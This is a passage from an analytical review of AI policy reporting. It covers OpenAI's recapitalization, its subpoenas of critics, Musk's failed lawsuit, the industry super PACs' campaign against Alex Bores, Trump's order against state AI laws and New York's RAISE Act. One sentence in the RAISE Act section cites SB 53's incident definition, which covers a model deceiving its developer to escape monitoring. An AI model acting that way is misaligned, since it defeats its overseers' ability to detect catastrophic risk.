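At the other extreme, Lovely valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that, whereas a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. The Foundation would also get the additional shares OpenAI promised it if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

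The Foundation therefore did well if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but badly if it builds the technology it was founded to build. Lovely thought the investors' fight to remove the caps suggested they believed the second outcome might happen, since the caps would cost them money only if OpenAI did spectacularly well. Not For Private Gain also worried that the promised shares give the nonprofit a reason to want rapid growth, which could influence its safety committee when it decides whether to hold back a model.

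Eleven days before the deal closed, Transformer wrote that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would "reportedly" have no special shareholder rights and would only nominate directors. The final terms gave the Foundation more control. It appoints directors outright, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

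### The subpoenas and Musk's lawsuit

During the negotiations, OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, which had opposed the restructuring and helped draft SB 53. OpenAI asked who funded Encode and whether it had had contact with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the restructuring. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, The Decoder reported. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". He also alleged that OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to exempt companies from SB 53 if they worked with the federal government on testing AI.

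NBC News then found that OpenAI had subpoenaed more groups than previously known, including the 76-year-old San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI found no links to Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied Calvin's allegations and said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for the lawsuit. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said the subpoena to Encode "doesn't seem great".

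Kwon had a reasonable point about Musk, who owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether he was paying its other opponents. But many people disliked the restructuring for their own reasons. OpenAI may have wanted only evidence, but its subpoenas still made criticism more expensive, because a small nonprofit needs lawyers to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide.

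Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The day after the recapitalization, his lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk asked the court for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

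The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks of hearings, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed his claims.

In the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. But the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding on timing, which will make an appeal difficult. According to Fortune (2026), the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to go public. OpenAI's October 2025 structure survived the trial, and the two attorneys general remain mostly responsible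 for enforcing it.

### The industry's super PACs

OpenAI's duty to put its mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying, a gap that Not For Private Gain regretted. The duty also does not apply to what OpenAI's executives do with their own money. By February 2026, Brockman and other tech leaders, including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had put $50 million into Leading the Future, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Figures of $100 million or more also circulated, but they probably included pledges not yet paid.

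Even the lower figure was very large compared with what AI companies spent on lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI spent $920,000 on lobbying and Anthropic spent $1.01 million, both records. Meta spent $5.8 million, the most of any tech company.

Meta also had its own super PACs, and Leading the Future had a linked advocacy group, Build American AI. Another organization, Innovation Council Action, joined them in spring 2026. Transformer reported that it had David Sacks's blessing and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterms.

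Bloomberg Government described the 2024 elections as a success for the crypto industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, was the model for Leading the Future. Hashim doubts that Fairshake changed who won. Both can be true, because a super PAC that supports likely winners will have an excellent record even if its money makes no difference.

AI safety advocates had election money of their own. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Brad Carson created Public First, a group of pro-safety super PACs, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million in 2026. Anthropic also started a bipartisan committee funded by its employees.

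### The campaign against Alex Bores

When Alex Bores and Scott Wiener announced their campaigns for Congress in October 2025, Hashim expected the super PACs to target both as a warning to other politicians. Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, had recently written an opinion piece for Transformer. He raised $1.2 million on his first day as a candidate, apparently more than any House candidate had ever raised so fast.

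This could have been the grassroots support Hashim was looking for, but he noted that many early AI safety advocates were wealthy. Posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with them, urged readers to donate. Many commenters said they had given each candidate the maximum of about $7,000. At that rate, about 170 people could have given the whole $1.2 million. Hashim also recalled Carrick Flynn, whose 2022 campaign had failed despite the support of effective altruists.

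On November 17, news broke that Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its first target. Some of his allies were delighted. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of big tech companies, congratulated him the same day and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is hard to say how much its money mattered, because Bores could easily have lost without any intervention from the AI industry. He was running for the seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, and his opponents included Nadler's protégé, Micah Lasher. Hashim had called the competition stiff weeks before the super PAC named Bores as its target.

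The Information called the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for Leading the Future, because its attacks had turned a little-noticed local race into national news about AI. Bores, who lost, told supporters that the example set that night was "very much not the one they intended". Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, made a similar argument, saying that every candidate would now need a plan to keep AI from replacing voters and that AI had become "a litmus test".

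Leicht had feared that the money would frighten lawmakers even if it never won an election. One well-known defeat may be enough to frighten them. A state legislator considering an AI safety bill may well remember that the industry's super PAC targeted Bores and that he lost, even if its money was not the reason.

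## The fight over state AI laws

In early December 2025, supporters of preemption failed for a second time to get it through Congress. President Trump then signed an order against state AI laws, and eight days later New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers rewrite most of it. Transformer was the first to publish the full draft of Trump's order and the first to report the governor's plans for the RAISE Act.

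### The case for preemption and the case against

AI companies usually release the same model across the whole country. If state rules conflict, a developer has to satisfy all of them or follow the strictest one everywhere, which lets the strictest states set policy for the rest. The November draft of Trump's order made this argument and cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The signed version adds that 50 different sets of rules are hardest on startups. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, warned in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the RAISE Act could drive talent and capital out of New York.

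Supporters also point to China. Leading the Future said state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and let China win the race for AI leadership.

Hashim thought almost everyone preferred federal regulation of AI to state regulation, but he objected to preemption because its supporters had no serious federal standard to offer. Blocking state laws would therefore have removed SB 53's safety requirements without replacing them.

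Conflicting state rules are also less of a worry for frontier models than for other kinds of AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that the two states' laws have the same core transparency requirements, and that similar bills had appeared in Michigan and Utah. A company that complies in California has little extra to do in New York. Laws on algorithmic discrimination or child safety could differ much more between states.

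Trump himself undercut the argument about China. In the week he signed the order, he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, which Hashim thought gave away one of America's biggest advantages. A Chinese rival's access to better chips hurts an American company much more than having to publish a safety plan.

### The second attempt in Congress

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that he was looking at putting preemption into the NDAA. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for a "Federal Standard" that would protect children and prevent censorship. Hours earlier, he had reportedly met Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, the advocacy group linked to Leading the Future.

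On Wednesday, Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published the White House's draft in full for the first time. Other outlets had already reported on the document. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick immediately used the draft to threaten Congress with presidential action. By Thursday, House Republican leaders had reportedly asked the White House to hold off so they could keep negotiating.

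Republicans could not pass the defense bill alone, because it needed 60 votes in the Senate. The summer's moratorium was part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority there. Senator Brian Schatz and other Democrats opposed preemption, as did Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, and the Republican governors of Florida, Utah and Arkansas. On November 21 Transformer judged that the odds "still don't look good". On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for the measure.

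The next day, in Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, Hashim argued that the industry and its allies had overreached by twice asking for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. Leamer had already endorsed a framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier, and Hashim expected that the industry would have to start from that framework next time. He also thought the defeat had arguably made Trump look weak, and that Trump would "doubtless be wary" of listening to Leamer and his allies again.

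Trump signed the order eight days later. In Hashim's defense, his forecast was about Leamer's circle, and he wrote on December 12 that the AI industry had not asked for the order. But Transformer had noted that a central legal argument in the draft closely resembled one published in September by Andreessen Horowitz, which helps finance Leamer's group. That argument, that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, is still in the signed order. By late March 2026 the White House was again urging Congress to override state AI laws, and Trump had shown no sign of the wariness Hashim predicted.

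### What Trump signed

The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

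The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review of state laws and identify the "onerous" ones, a term the order does not define precisely. At a minimum, it had to list laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

States on that list could lose money. The Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program pays for high-speed internet, and the administration had changed the program's rules to save some of the funds. As far as federal law allows, the order makes states with onerous laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money not needed to build the networks. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their grants. A state that already has such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it receives the money.

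The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must also consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when its rules override state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs.

Finally, Sacks and Trump's science adviser were to draft a bill for Congress. The bill must not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

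The carve-outs have no equivalent in *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription of the draft posted on LessWrong. The draft criticized SB 53 as "complex and burdensome" and blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", nearly the same words Sacks had used against Anthropic in October. Trump's final order leaves out both passages and names only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

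Transformer was right to call the signed order less inflammatory than the draft, but the changes affected its tone more than its powers. The task force, the funding threat and the two regulators' assignments are almost the same in both versions.

### Why an order cannot void a state law

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, and an agency can do so by making a rule under powers Congress gave it. An executive order only directs the president's own officials. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force does not change any company's legal obligations. The Justice Department must still go to court and persuade a judge to block the state law.

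The FCC probably lacks the authority to override state AI laws, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, who noted that it had never issued rules of this kind for AI developers. It could publish voluntary guidance, but states would be free to ignore it.

Hashim called the order "legally messy, possibly unconstitutional" without explaining why. That description is too broad for most of the order, which looks constitutional because a president may tell the attorney general to sue, ask for a study or propose a bill. It is fair for the funding conditions, since the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, and Congress created BEAD to expand internet access, not to influence AI law. The words "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" soften the threat, but officials still have to work out how much of it is legal.

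### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

On the day Trump signed, Lapowsky reported in another Transformer exclusive that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's, according to two people who had seen her edits. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) credited Transformer with the news.

The largest cut in Hochul's version was a ban on deploying models that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI-assisted weapons. Hochul's version also dropped a provision for smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, which lawmakers had included to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. One source said this "let China off the hook".

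Lapowsky judged the rewritten bill largely redundant because the big developers already had to follow the same rules in California. It would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too. Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul was weakening a bill meant to go further than SB 53, and one saw little difference between signing the new version and vetoing it.

Lapowsky was slightly too harsh when she wrote that developers would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred. SB 53's definition of an incident, which New York later copied, also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

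One source's "gut reaction" was that Leading the Future had scared Hochul with its attack ad against Bores that week. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said campaign donations had no effect on her decisions. The timing fits the source's guess, but a guess is weak evidence, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Phillips-Robins and Singer offered a simpler explanation, that the California text was less likely to provoke the industry.

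Hochul and the sponsors reached a deal within eight days. New York governors can sign a bill after lawmakers promise to change it the following year through a "chapter amendment". On December 19, Hochul signed the text lawmakers had passed in June, which both sides had agreed to amend. In her memo, which DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6 and finished passing it on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed it on March 27.

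The final text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares it with the June bill and SB 53. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the revenue threshold in the December deal, and the sponsors' announcement gives most of the deal's other terms.

| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | December 19 deal | March 2026 amendment |
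|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53, except for universities doing research |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
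| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Limit on releasing dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Only what the developer's own safety framework says | No separate ban | Only what the developer's own safety framework says |
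| Oversight | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers | The same new office, with power to write rules |
| Main source | Cooley | Cooley | New York State Senate | New York State Senate |

The amendment's fines for breaking the safety rules apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the law sets no such fine if they don't.

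### Was the law gutted?

Transformer wrote in the subtitle of its December 12 briefing that Hochul "guts the RAISE Act". A week later, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, called the signed law "an enormous win", and the sponsors emphasized in their announcement what it added to California's rules. Bores was angrier in Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, where he accused "AI oligarchs" of trying to buy statehouses after buying the White House.

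Julie Samuels, who leads the lobbying group Tech:NYC, welcomed the alignment with California because it would "help create a de facto national standard". But Lapowsky's sources said that her group had privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's during the negotiations, and that Hochul went further than the group had asked.

The critics are right about the release ban. Under the final law, a developer whose tests reveal a serious danger can still release the model if its own published framework allows it. Hochul had a point that "unreasonable risk" is vague, but lawmakers could have defined the term more precisely instead of removing the ban. Without the ban, companies set their own limits, and the state can fine them for ignoring those limits but not for choosing weak ones.

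The switch from computing costs to revenue also matters for companies that build powerful models before they sell anything. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong post by a supporter of the bill, gave Safe Superintelligence as an example, but its writer conceded that the June bill would not have affected the company either unless it deployed a model.

Some of the final terms are stricter than those in the June bill. The amendment covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the old threshold. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, where trouble may first appear. The new office can require more reporting without new legislation, a power California's regulator lacks. The sponsors also won a 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, neither of which was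 in Hochul's original proposal as Lapowsky described it.

Lawmakers removed independent audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before passing it in June, so Hochul was not responsible for those cuts, though Cooley attributes them to the amendment. Both provisions appear in an earlier version on the New York State Senate's website. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported the removal at the time and quoted Bores as saying that New York labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

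The word "guts" fits the proposal Transformer reported, which kept little of the original bill, but it is too strong for the final law. That law is somewhat tougher than SB 53 overall, though it omits the only rule in the original bill that could have stopped a release regardless of a company's own policy.

### What followed in 2026

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, through the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

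The broadband threat, which depended on that list, did not stop New York Governor Hochul from signing the amendment about two weeks after the deadline. Hashim had predicted in December that states like New York and California would probably ignore the order while the courts dealt with it.

In April the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* said this appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional discrimination while exempting some efforts to promote diversity.

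That argument would be little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risks rather than discrimination. DWT thought both laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, whereas Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the administration had moved on to other laws. The choice of Colorado fits their view better, although the order's language on compelled disclosure could still support a case against either safety law.

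Congress remains the more serious threat to state laws, but the main proposals there have changed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models but leave stronger state laws in place. A bill Anthropic circulated privately would override some state laws. After Politico published it in October, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
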